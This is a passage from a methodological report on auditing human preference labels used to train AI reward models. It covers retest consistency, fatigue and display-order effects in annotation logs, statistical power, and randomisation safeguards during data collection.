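The same uncertainty affects preference labels. Suppose raters see each pair twice and make the same choice 62.5% of the time. They may have a firm preference on a quarter of the pairs and choose at random on the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5). Or they may have a weak preference on every pair and choose the answer they prefer 75% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Three quarters of the labels carry no information in the first case, while every label carries a little in the second.

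Answers may also be unstable because people often build a preference while they answer, instead of looking up one they already have. Slovic (1995) describes this view in *The construction of preference*. The evidence comes partly from preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher when they score the two separately. A constructed preference draws on real considerations, so it isn't random, but the wording or layout can affect which ones come to mind.

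*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested how firmly people hold their preferences between AI answers. After a participant had chosen an answer, the experimenters presented the other one as the participant's choice. Of 50 participants, 39 noticed none of the four swaps. Some of them still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so missing the swap doesn't prove that they had no preference. But the result suggests that asking raters to confirm a choice is a poor substitute for having them judge the same pair again.

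### How often people reverse a choice

The most careful retests of pairwise choices concern kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The researchers repeated six pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, varying which patient appeared on the left. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, participants made their usual choice about 99% of the time or more on the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones.

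*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people, who departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average. Two answers from the same person differ more often than this. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

There is less evidence about chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so fewer than 32% were outright reversals. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from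 about 57% to 79%, and it would be wider if it allowed for differences between the ten people.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports much steadier raters. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale, even though agreement between raters was low. But these raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better, and one point is a wide margin on that scale.

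### Accidental repeats in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets that were not designed for retesting. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 68,371 scored answers from people's conversations with chatbots. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains American raters' judgments of how harmful prompts are. Both use scales of about 100 points. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

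By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. In the most striking case, a rater saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

However, many of the inconsistent pairs were not true repeats, and a rater who gives different scores to different answers may be rating them correctly. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and 44 of those also came from the same model. The paper does not report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases aren't enough to calculate how often raters were inconsistent.

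The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they judged one prompt more harmful, such as a more graphic request about cruelty to a cat. By the definitions in their appendix, raters in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases scored the more harmful prompt higher, as the researchers thought they should.

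The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The two figures probably come from different sets of pairs. An appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold and reports that 54.9% of them were inconsistent. That larger set probably includes many pairs of different answers to the same message. PRISM has more than 50,000 such pairs, because participants scored about 2.5 answers per message on average. If these make up most of the larger set, the 56.4% mainly measures how often raters thought one answer was clearly better than another. The 19.9% is closer to a retest result, but it still includes some pairs of different answers.

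The cleanest evidence comes from the three pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms, where a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0.

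The last two rates are similar but would affect training differently. Average scores for the software questions were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, so the changes mostly cancelled out across raters. The reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted scores in a common direction, which a model trained on them could learn. This assumes the requests are equivalent. One mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown, so some raters may have had a reason to score them differently.

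### What the 44 exact repeats can show

Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 exact repeats by hand. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in using the scale or reading the answer, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. That opinion was about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

The researchers classified cases partly by what the text was about. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting, so they counted all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This is plausible, but it means the link they found between generic content and non-attitudes results partly from how they classified the cases.

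Another explanation is that a score depends on the other answers on the screen. A plain greeting might get 100 beside three bad replies and 50 beside three better ones. Scores would then change even though the rater's preferences had not. A reward model trained only on which answer the rater preferred would be unaffected, as long as the order of the answers stayed the same.

### Consistency and judgments of harm

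Ghafouri and colleagues also compared more and less consistent raters in PluriHarms. To gauge consistency, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

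The half of raters with higher ratios judged content 13.2 points less harmful on average. The researchers also simulated five-rater panels that decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases judgments towards leniency rather than merely adding noise.

This measure, however, compares a rater's scores for different items on the same theme, not repeated scores for the same item. Suppose a privacy theme contains a question about where a chief executive went to college and a request for pupils' personal details. A rater who scores them 5 and 80 has distinguished between them, but looks less consistent than one who scores both 90. The first rater also looks more lenient because their average is lower, so part of the link between inconsistency and leniency could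 come from how the researchers measured consistency.

The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. Seventeen would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and the combined 28 would be about 18.6% of 150. The researchers compared each half with the full group but not with a randomly chosen half, which would also have flipped some close verdicts.

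### Difficult choices or inattentive raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against a simpler explanation for all these results, that raters were not paying attention. They say that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items, and that it varies with the content and wording of the prompt.

The second point is weak because people probably pay the least attention to dull items, and greetings are among the dullest. The researchers themselves blame careless reading for some cases, such as a score of 91 for an answer that only repeated the user's message.

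The kidney studies are better evidence. Boerstler and colleagues found that on controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one pair. Together with the near-perfect repeats on easy pairs, this suggests that people changed their answers because the choice was close, not because they rushed. Keswani and colleagues also found slightly more changes among people who took longer. But a volunteer deciding who gets a kidney may concentrate harder than a rater who has already judged hundreds of chatbot answers that week, so inattention could matter more in commercial labelling.

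### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

The main argument for filtering is that unstable choices are harder to learn from. Keswani and colleagues trained a small model on each participant's choices and tested it on other choices by the same person. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Removing unstable raters would therefore probably make a dataset more predictable.

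But a more predictable dataset isn't necessarily a better one. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly predictable and can pass all four checks. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that using these checks to filter or down-weight raters improves a reward model.

Filtering out inconsistent raters could do harm. Random rating errors mostly shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, whereas removing a group of raters can change which answers score higher. In PluriHarms, removing the inconsistent raters would make the remaining judgments harsher. That would be an improvement only if the lenient raters were wrong, which their inconsistency doesn't establish.

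Some changes may also be legitimate. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. Those people may have become tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case the developer should prefer the late ones. The developer can't tell which happened from the choices alone.

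Companies can't easily avoid the problem by recruiting selectively. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, raters' age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* filtered comparisons instead of people. It tested reward models only on comparisons where a participant had called one option "much better", because people repeated those choices more often. This keeps every rater but leaves out close choices, where extraneous influences matter most. The safest reason to remove a rater is that they don't repeat their choices on easy pairs, since attentive people in the kidney studies almost always did.

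### A worked design

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that repeats make up 5% to 8% of a rater's work, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. If 50 raters each label 400 pairs, giving each rater 20 repeats would add 1,000 labels, or 5%, to the original 20,000.

1. **Choose the pairs at random.** Easy and difficult pairs should appear in their usual proportions, because a set of difficult pairs would make every rater look unreliable.
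2. **Leave enough time.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 20 other items between the two showings, and separate sessions where possible. Simon (2008) found that the act of deciding temporarily shifts people's preferences, and that the shift had faded after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A short gap can therefore make people look too consistent, while a gap of several weeks allows real changes of mind. Placing half of the repeats later the same day and half about a week later would show how much the gap matters.
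3. **Disguise the repeats.** The auditor should mix them with ordinary work, swap the display order in half of them, and avoid prompts that people will remember. The text should stay the same, since any change would turn the repeat into a rewording test.
4. **Count the changed choices.** A repeat always comes later than the original, so the auditor should also allow for trends within a session.

Suppose raters change 200 of the 1,000 choices, a flip rate of 20%. Random clicking would produce 50%, so a simple estimate of reliability is:

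reliability = 1 − 2 × flip rate = 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60

The result is 0 for raters who choose by coin toss and 1 for raters who never change their answers. If every rater had a fixed preference on each pair and sometimes slipped, a flip rate of 20% would mean that about 11% of labels were slips (2 × 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 0.20).

The uncertainty in the average flip rate depends on how much raters differ, so the auditor should first calculate a flip rate for each rater. If the 50 rates have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the standard error of their average is 13 / √50, or about 1.8 points. The 95% interval for the flip rate is then roughly 16% to 24%, and the interval for reliability is 0.53 to 0.67.

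An auditor learns much less about one rater from twenty repeats. A rater who changes four answers has a flip rate of 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 42%, so ranking raters by flip rate would mostly reflect luck. The repeats can still help identify raters who click at random. Reviewing everyone with eight or more changes will catch about 87% of random clickers and wrongly flag about 3% of raters whose true flip rate is 20%.

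The auditor can then combine the repeats with agreement between raters. If two raters choose the same answer 70% of the time, the same formula gives 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40, compared with 0.60 for one rater on two occasions. About 40% of the variation in single labels then comes from judgments that raters share, 20% from lasting differences between them, and the remaining 40% from occasion noise. If all the raters like long answers, that preference is part of the shared 40%, and more repeats won't separate it from a shared judgment of quality.

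## Testing annotation logs for fatigue, order and time effects

Repeated items show how often raters change their choices, but not whether those choices drift during a shift or recover after a break. To test for that, an auditor needs the annotation log, which records who judged which pair, when, and in what order. Many errors in the court studies came from a missing data field, an outcome measure chosen late, or cases heard early that differed from those heard later.

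### What the log should contain

The table lists the fields an auditor needs and the court problem that each one addresses.

| Field | What to record | Problem in the court studies |
|---|---|---|
| Times | When the pair appeared and when the rater chose, with the time zone | The heat study used Greenwich hours, and completion dates in place of hearing dates |
| Position | Place in the session, and place since the last break | Position and minutes rose together in the parole data |
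| Breaks | Start, end, and who decided the timing | Parole judges chose when to stop |
| Skips | Every pair that a rater saw but did not label | Two studies counted postponed or withdrawn cases as refusals |
| Display order | Which answer the rater saw first | None, since judges decide one case at a time |
| Assignment rule | How the software picks the next pair for each rater | Two papers on the same parole boards disagree about how the order arose |

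Even good logs can lack some of these fields. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. The data recorded the time of every call to the second, but not when shifts or breaks began. The researchers had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, so twenty minutes of paperwork looked like a break.

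Time zones also cause errors. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) used a labelling tool that stores timestamps in universal time, which is two hours behind South African time. Anyone who read those timestamps as local time would date a label made at 12:30 a.m. on Tuesday to 10:30 p.m. on Monday.

A test for order effects requires the order in which the rater saw the answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people in its data preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time. Shuffling the answers after the vote would produce a figure close to 50% even if every voter had picked the left-hand answer.

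### Outcomes chosen in advance

It is not obvious which of two answers a tired rater would favour, so it is easy to explain any pattern as fatigue afterwards. Andersson and colleagues consider this freedom the main weakness of research on decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions tires people and changes their later decisions. They therefore wrote down their hypotheses, exclusion rules and tests, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the data.

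An auditor of preference data could commit to three outcomes:

- the share of choices that go to the longer answer, among pairs whose lengths differ by at least a fifth
- the share that go to the answer shown first
- the share that go to the more agreeable answer, among pairs where one answer agrees with the user more than the other does

General harshness can't affect any of these. A fourth outcome could be based on a hypothesis from the nurse study, that tired nurses would fall back on the rating they most often gave to that type of call. For a rater, the equivalent is the side of the screen they usually pick. If some raters drift towards the left and others towards the right, the overall share for the first answer stays at 50%, but the share of choices that match each rater's habit rises.

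Researchers have to name their measure before they see the data, because otherwise a reader can't tell how many they tried. In the sleep study, for example, a second measure of harshness gave the opposite result.

### When raters skip long pairs

Suppose raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time when both answers are long and 50% of the time when both are short. Their judgment never changes, but late in a shift they start to skip pairs of long answers.

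| | Early in the shift | Late in the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Long pairs labelled | 500 | 200 |
| Longer answer chosen | 350 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Short pairs labelled | 500 | 800 |
| Longer answer chosen | 250 (50%) | 400 (50%) |
| Longer answer chosen, all pairs | 600 (60%) | 540 (54%) |

The overall share falls by 6 percentage points, but stratifying, which means comparing early and late labels within each type of pair, removes the fall completely. Applying the early mix of half long and half short pairs to the late rates also removes it: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%. An auditor who ran only an ordinary significance test on the overall share might conclude that tired raters lose their taste for long answers, because chance would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time.

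This is selective dropout, which Glöckner's simulation produced with a time limit instead of a skip button. If the software still offers long and short pairs equally often, raters must be skipping 600 of the 800 long pairs they see late in the shift. The skip field records these skips, which are missing from a dataset that contains only finished labels.

Stratifying works only if the types are fine enough. Suppose half of the long pairs are reports, where the longer answer wins 80% of the time, and half are stories, where it wins 60%. If tired raters skip all the reports and none of the stories, the longer answer's win rate among long pairs falls from 70% to 60%, and stratifying by length doesn't remove this false trend. An auditor can check for this problem by sending a sample of the skipped pairs to fresh raters. If their choices differ from the choices on labelled pairs of the same type,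 the types are too coarse.

Raters drop out of the data, as pairs do. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed nine million annotations by crowdworkers, most of them descriptions of images, and found that accuracy hardly changed over weeks and months. Workers who described images started at 97.9% and ended at 96.6%. But the trend covers only the 657 of those 2,674 workers who completed at least 100 tasks. When the researchers ran an experiment with strict acceptance standards, the weaker workers tended to leave. The stable accuracy of those who stayed is therefore weak evidence of how the others would have fared. Everyone in the study was also free to stop when tired, and a vendor's rater on a fixed shift may not be.

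### Comparing each rater with the same rater

A regression can handle many types of pair at once. A reasonable model for the first outcome is:

log-odds of choosing the longer answer = baseline for this rater on this day + baseline for this type of pair + a × hours since the last break + b × log(position in the session)

The auditor is mainly interested in the coefficient a. If a is 0.08 and position has no effect, a rater who chooses the longer answer 60% of the time just after a break will choose it about 66% of the time three hours later.

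The rater's baseline matters because raters have different tastes and work different hours. If people who like long answers tend to work the night shift, raters will choose longer answers more often at night even if nobody's preferences change. The parole and asylum studies likewise adjusted for how lenient or strict each judge was.

Using a separate baseline for each day helps distinguish a sudden change between days from a gradual trend. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, had annotators work through items in random order and mark the contrasts they found annoying. One annotator's rate was flat within each of two batches labelled on different days, but the difference between the batches made it look like a steady climb. For the most recent papers, the rate was 5.6% in the first batch and 10.0% in the second.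 Fatigue building up during a session therefore did not cause the increase.

The model uses the logarithm of a task's position because raters learn quickly at first. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose which of two social-media posts moderators should review first. They averaged 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the fifteenth. Faster choices alone are not evidence of fatigue, since people were unlikely to be tired by the second pair. The study also modeled the trend with the logarithm of the task number and a baseline for each person.

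The model can separate time since a break from position only if breaks come at different points in different sessions. Hour of the day is a poor substitute for either. Andersson and colleagues found a pattern by time of day that looked like fatigue in their pilot data of 203,100 calls, but the kinds of patients who call also change through the day. They dropped the measure and instead compared nurses whose shifts overlapped. Between 1pm and 5pm, some nurses were near the end of a morning shift and had worked 6.5 hours on average, while others had just started and had worked 0.6 hours on average. Both groups took calls from the same queue. A vendor with staggered shifts could make the same comparison if its software sends each pair to whichever rater is free.

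### Placebo tests

A placebo test looks for an effect where none should exist. Three are useful for a log.

The first test replaces the rater's choice with something the rater can't influence, such as the prompt's topic or the difference in length between the answers. If the order of pairs is arbitrary, these features should not change with position. The test covers only recorded features, which is why Danziger and colleagues' version missed the prisoners without lawyers.

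The second test uses invented breaks. The auditor takes long stretches of work without a break, marks a random point in each as if the rater had rested there, and measures how the rater's choices change across it. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large a jump can arise from chance and the ordinary drift of the work. A jump at the real breaks is interesting only if it is larger than nearly all the jumps at invented ones. Even then it could be a coincidence, as Roodman pointed out about the heat study's placebo tests, so failing such a test is more informative than passing it.

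The auditor writes a program that simulates raters who never tire. Each simulated rater chooses the longer answer with a fixed probability for each type of pair. The auditor sends these choices through the real queue, with its time limits and skips, and then through the cleaning code used on the real labels. If the preference for longer answers still appears to change over a session, the change is an artefact of the queue or the code. Glöckner ran a similar simulation for the study of parole judges, years after it was published.

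### Allowing for the number of tests

Three outcomes, four measures of time (position, minutes since a break, hour and weekday) and five types of pair make 60 possible tests. If time has no effect on any of the outcomes, about three of the tests will still be significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 60 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.0008, which few modest real effects could reach. Naming a few main tests and treating the rest as exploratory is better. With one main test for each of the three outcomes, the threshold is 0.017, which requires about a third more labels than a single test at 0.05.

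An auditor can also look for patterns in one month's labels and then test them on the next month's. Andersson and colleagues did this with their pilot data and a later sample. They fixed even minor rules beforehand, such as counting a gap as a break only if it lasted between 8 and 40 minutes. They admit the exact numbers are arbitrary, but because they chose them in advance, they couldn't adjust them to improve the result.

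The same discipline would have made the heat and football results easier to trust.

### How many labels the audit needs

An audit with too few labels will find nothing, and the developer may take that as a clean bill of health. To have 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, a comparison of early and late labels needs roughly:

labels per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

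Here p₁ and p₂ are the early and late shares, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For a fall from 60% to 54%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.248) / 0.0036, or about 1,070.

| Fall from 60% | Court result of roughly that size | Labels per group if independent | Labels per group, 50 per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | Newer parole rulings, before adjustment | 40 | 80 |
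| 6 points | American arraignment court | 1,070 | 2,110 |
| 2 points | Football and asylum | 9,500 | 18,800 |

The last column adjusts for the design effect, assuming 50 labels per rater and an intraclass correlation of 0.02 between labels from the same rater. This multiplies the requirement by 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The correlation for preference labels is unknown. In the nurse study, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.003 to 0.063, depending on the outcome and the sample. With 50 labels per rater, the lowest value would multiply the requirement by about 1.15 and the highest by about 4.1.

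The extra labels are necessary when different people supply the early and late labels. If every rater supplies both, a rater's lasting preference for long answers cancels out of the comparison. The uncertainty then depends on how much drift varies between raters, and an audit can often use fewer labels.

Only labels on pairs where one answer agrees more with the user count toward the sample. If one pair in five is like this, an auditor who wants 9,500 such labels per group has to collect 47,500 per group. Small vendors will rarely have enough to detect a shift of 2 points. They should report the confidence interval to show whether the audit ruled out a shift as small as 2 points or only one as large as 20.

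### What annotation studies have found

The clearest evidence that order affects annotators is that a worker's label can depend on the one they gave just before. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested for this in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, controlling for the correct answer. In one task, which resembled a preference comparison, workers read about two events and said which happened first. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, the odds of giving a label were about 0.57 times as high after the same label as after the opposite one. A worker with a 50% chance of giving a label after the opposite one would therefore have about a 36% chance after the same one. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the gambler's fallacy, as in the study of asylum judges, or a contrast between neighbouring items.

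When workers scored translations on a 100-point scale, the effect was reversed, and a good translation raised the score of the next one. The influence was small among good workers and shrank over a batch, with each extra point on one translation raising the next score by 0.044 points in the first third and 0.015 in the last third. Fatigue should have made the influence grow. The researchers think workers were still learning to use the scale at the start.

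Averaging scores across workers also did not remove the effect, because every worker in a batch saw the translations in the same order. With one worker, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. With the average of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12. An auditor who finds that all raters received the same queue therefore cannot count on more raters to remove the problem.

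In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied whether a tweet's position in a batch affects how annotators label it. They had 908 people label tweets for hate speech and offensive language in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language. The researchers suggest that tired or bored annotators look less carefully, but they could not test this.

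The p-values make the evidence for the slope look stronger than it is. About 15 people labelled each tweet, and all of them saw it in the same position. If the milder tweets happened to fall late in their batches, all 15 or so labels for each one would add to the apparent decline. The published standard errors are about what 44,550 independent labels would give. If two people's labels for the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard errors would be more than twice as large. The fall in "offensive language" would remain significant, but the fall in "hate speech" would not. Showing the tweets to each person in a separate random order would have avoided the problem.

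Abdulmumin and colleagues followed three students who labelled about 3,500 Setswana tweets, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the students were labelling automatically.

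Longer runs of the same label can also come from a change in the mix of tweets. If three labels are equally common and the order is random, runs average 1.5 labels. If one label rises to 60% and the others fall to 20% each, the average run rises to 1.8 labels, even if the annotator is just as careful.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The researchers point out that the later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines, which spread the work over more days. Students who stayed within a minute of each other for hundreds of tweets may also have been sitting in the same room, and could have discussed the difficult ones even though the software hid their labels from each other. With three annotators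 and no random assignment, the log isn't enough to distinguish these explanations from fatigue.

In the study, the students' typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but they sped up mostly before their agreement dropped, and they were no more likely to disagree on tweets they labelled quickly. A steady pace is therefore poor evidence that raters are choosing consistently.

Andersson and colleagues ran the strictest test and found no effect of fatigue. Nurses at the end of a morning shift rated calls no more urgently than nurses who had just arrived, and chose their own default ratings no more often. Ratings before and after breaks did not differ either. In all the main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. However, the researchers planned the sample to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points,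 so they could have missed an effect of 2 points. Nurses also have more reason than annotators to stay alert, because a wrong rating could leave a sick person at home.

### What is known about preference raters

No published study has established whether people comparing AI answers increasingly favour the longer, first-shown or more agreeable one as a shift goes on. The few studies that mention fatigue either measure something else or assume it isn't a problem.

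Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, comes closest to such a test. Fifteen professional annotators compared pairs of answers, five with a simple choice, five with a five-point scale, and five with sliders for support and opposition. Du reports a "quality degradation rate" of 0.08 per hour for simple choices, 0.06 for the scale and 0.03 for the sliders, which Du invented. The paper does not define quality or give any margin of error, and five people per group are too few to separate a method's effect from the annotators' own habits. Even if the figures are right, they don't show whether the later choices were random or leaned in one direction.

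For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories. To check for fatigue, the researchers plotted how long each comparison took. The fastest rater's pace stayed steady. The researchers did not test whether raters' choices changed over the sequence of comparisons, although they could have done so with the same log.

Other projects take precautions without measuring the problem. *SIPO* (2025), which collected preferences between generated images, gave each group of annotators 200 comparisons in random order and let them rest whenever they liked, to keep fatigue from systematically affecting later comparisons. These breaks may well help, but they have the same weakness as the parole study, because raters can choose to stop when a hard pair appears. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes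 assigning work according to annotators' mood and fatigue, but tested the idea on simulated annotators, whose fatigue followed rules written by the researchers.

### Testing the distress hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters who work under strain come to prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings and put off practical advice. Four of their five formal predictions are about how trained models behave, but the first is that raters' preference for validating answers should keep rising as they see more distressing content. They also describe several traces that this shift should leave in a log.

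| Expected trace | Test | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for validation rises with total exposure | Follow the same rater's choices as hours of distressing content add up | Experience also adds up, and vendors may give hard prompts to trusted raters |
| Choices drift within a session after many sensitive prompts | Compare choices after a heavy and a light run of prompts, on the same topic | Neighbouring prompts may be alike |
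| Strain carries over from safety work | Compare a rater's choices after days of safety labelling and after other days | The vendor decides who rotates, and when |
| Raters under shared conditions shift together | Look for jumps in the same week across one vendor's raters | A new rubric or a new model version |

The last trace is the weakest evidence, because raters who follow a new rubric should all change their choices in the same week, and that would show only that they had read it. The test is weaker when rater IDs are missing, since an auditor can then look for almost nothing except jumps over time and drift by topic.

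Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also say their hypothesis would lose support if choices stay stable over time once the auditor allows for topic, model version and rubric changes, or if raters with known IDs show no drift within sessions. Two placebo tests would strengthen the audit. The first looks for a link between a rater's choices today and the distressing prompts they will see tomorrow. Those prompts can't affect today's choices, so any link must come from how the vendor assigns work. The second measures the shift on neutral questions, where it should be close to zero because there is no distress to validate.

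The direction of the effect is uncertain. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one annotator of hate speech said that on days when they were irritated by how sensitive everyone seemed, they might mark a tweet as acceptable. Another had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes during such work. The first account suggests that strain can make a rater less sympathetic, the opposite of what Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict. Although this is only one person's recollection, it is a good reason to use a two-sided test.

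Random assignment would give stronger evidence of what causes differences in ratings than any log could. If the software randomly chose which raters received many distressing prompts in a given week, neither the raters' experience nor the vendor's choices could explain a difference between the groups. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral and deliberately stressful conditions, and add that such a study would need ethical review because it could harm people with past trauma.

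### An experiment with breaks and two reward models

A log can show that choices changed during a shift, but a developer also needs to know whether the change affects the reward model. Kern, Eckman and colleagues ran a similar test in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023). They collected five sets of labels for the same tweets, varying only how the screens presented the questions, and trained a separate language model on each set. The models differed considerably in their performance and predictions. Nobody appears to have compared models trained on preference labels from early and late in a shift.

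The experiment could run as follows:

1. **Use experienced raters.** For newcomers, the early labels would reflect learning as much as freshness.
2. **Randomise the pairs.** Each rater receives pairs from one shared pool in a separate random order, and the software randomises which answer comes first.
3. **Randomise sessions and breaks.** Chance decides whether a session lasts one hour or three, and whether a long session includes a ten-minute break every 45 minutes. Raters may still stop at any time, but the analysis keeps them in the group to which chance assigned them.
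4. **Train two reward models.** From the long sessions without scheduled breaks, the auditor takes pairs that one rater judged in the first 45 minutes and another judged after two hours. One model learns from the early labels and the other from the late labels, with the same pairs and the same settings.
5. **Measure the effect of chance.** The auditor shuffles the early and late labels of each pair, trains two more models, and repeats this perhaps twenty times.
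6. **Compare the scores.** All the models score the same counterfactual pairs, such as a plain answer and a padded version of it, and predict fresh labels from rested raters.

Session length matters because short sessions might never produce fatigue. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports a laboratory study in which people labelling conversations began to show signs of fatigue after an hour.

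Assigning breaks at random separates the effect of rest from the effect of position, which the parole data could not do. Raters who have just rested can be compared with raters who have not, when both groups are on their hundredth pair. A break that everyone takes, like the compulsory one at the midpoint in *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026), may reduce fatigue but leaves no comparison group. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) scheduled breaks for content moderators, giving them 30 seconds after every 20 items, but could not monitor what they did with the time.

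Suppose the shuffled models differ by no more than 0.05 points in how they score padding. If the late model scores padded answers 0.25 points higher than the early model does, relative to the plain versions, tired raters have taught it to favour length. If instead all of the late model's score gaps are about a quarter smaller, including the gap between correct and incorrect answers, the raters have mostly made more random errors. The first result would justify shorter sessions or giving late labels less weight. With the second result, the developer could compare the cost of more labels with the cost of giving raters more breaks.

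If the early and late models are as alike as the shuffled ones, fatigue has little practical importance for that group of raters, even if a regression on a million labels gives a statistically significant slope. This result would hold only for sessions of up to three hours, so a vendor whose raters work eight-hour days would need to run a longer test.

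## Preventing and correcting rater artefacts

If one model's answers always appear on the left, no later calculation can determine how many of its wins came from its position. Randomising the order beforehand would have avoided this with almost no effort. Other artefacts are also usually easier to prevent than to correct, because every correction relies on an assumption about how raters go wrong, and that assumption often can't be tested using the labels alone.

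### Safeguards during collection

Randomizing the display order breaks the link between an answer's position and the model that wrote it. It takes a line of code and an extra field in the log. If two raters judge the same pair, the software can show each order once to balance the orders within the pair.

A position habit still makes choices less sensitive to quality, even when the order is random. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of AI judges, gives the size of the loss for answers of nearly equal quality:

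fitted lead = true lead × (1 − D²)

D is the difference between an answer's win rate when it comes first and its win rate when it comes second. It does little harm if raters add half a point to the first answer, but if they add four points, less than a tenth of the lead is left.

Hiding the models' names helps for the same reason. *WorldJen* (2026), which ranks video generators, showed its seven expert annotators only "Video A" and "Video B" and randomized the left–right order for each pair. It also cites the annotators' 66.9% agreement as a reason not to worry about bias, but annotators who share a bias would also agree with each other.

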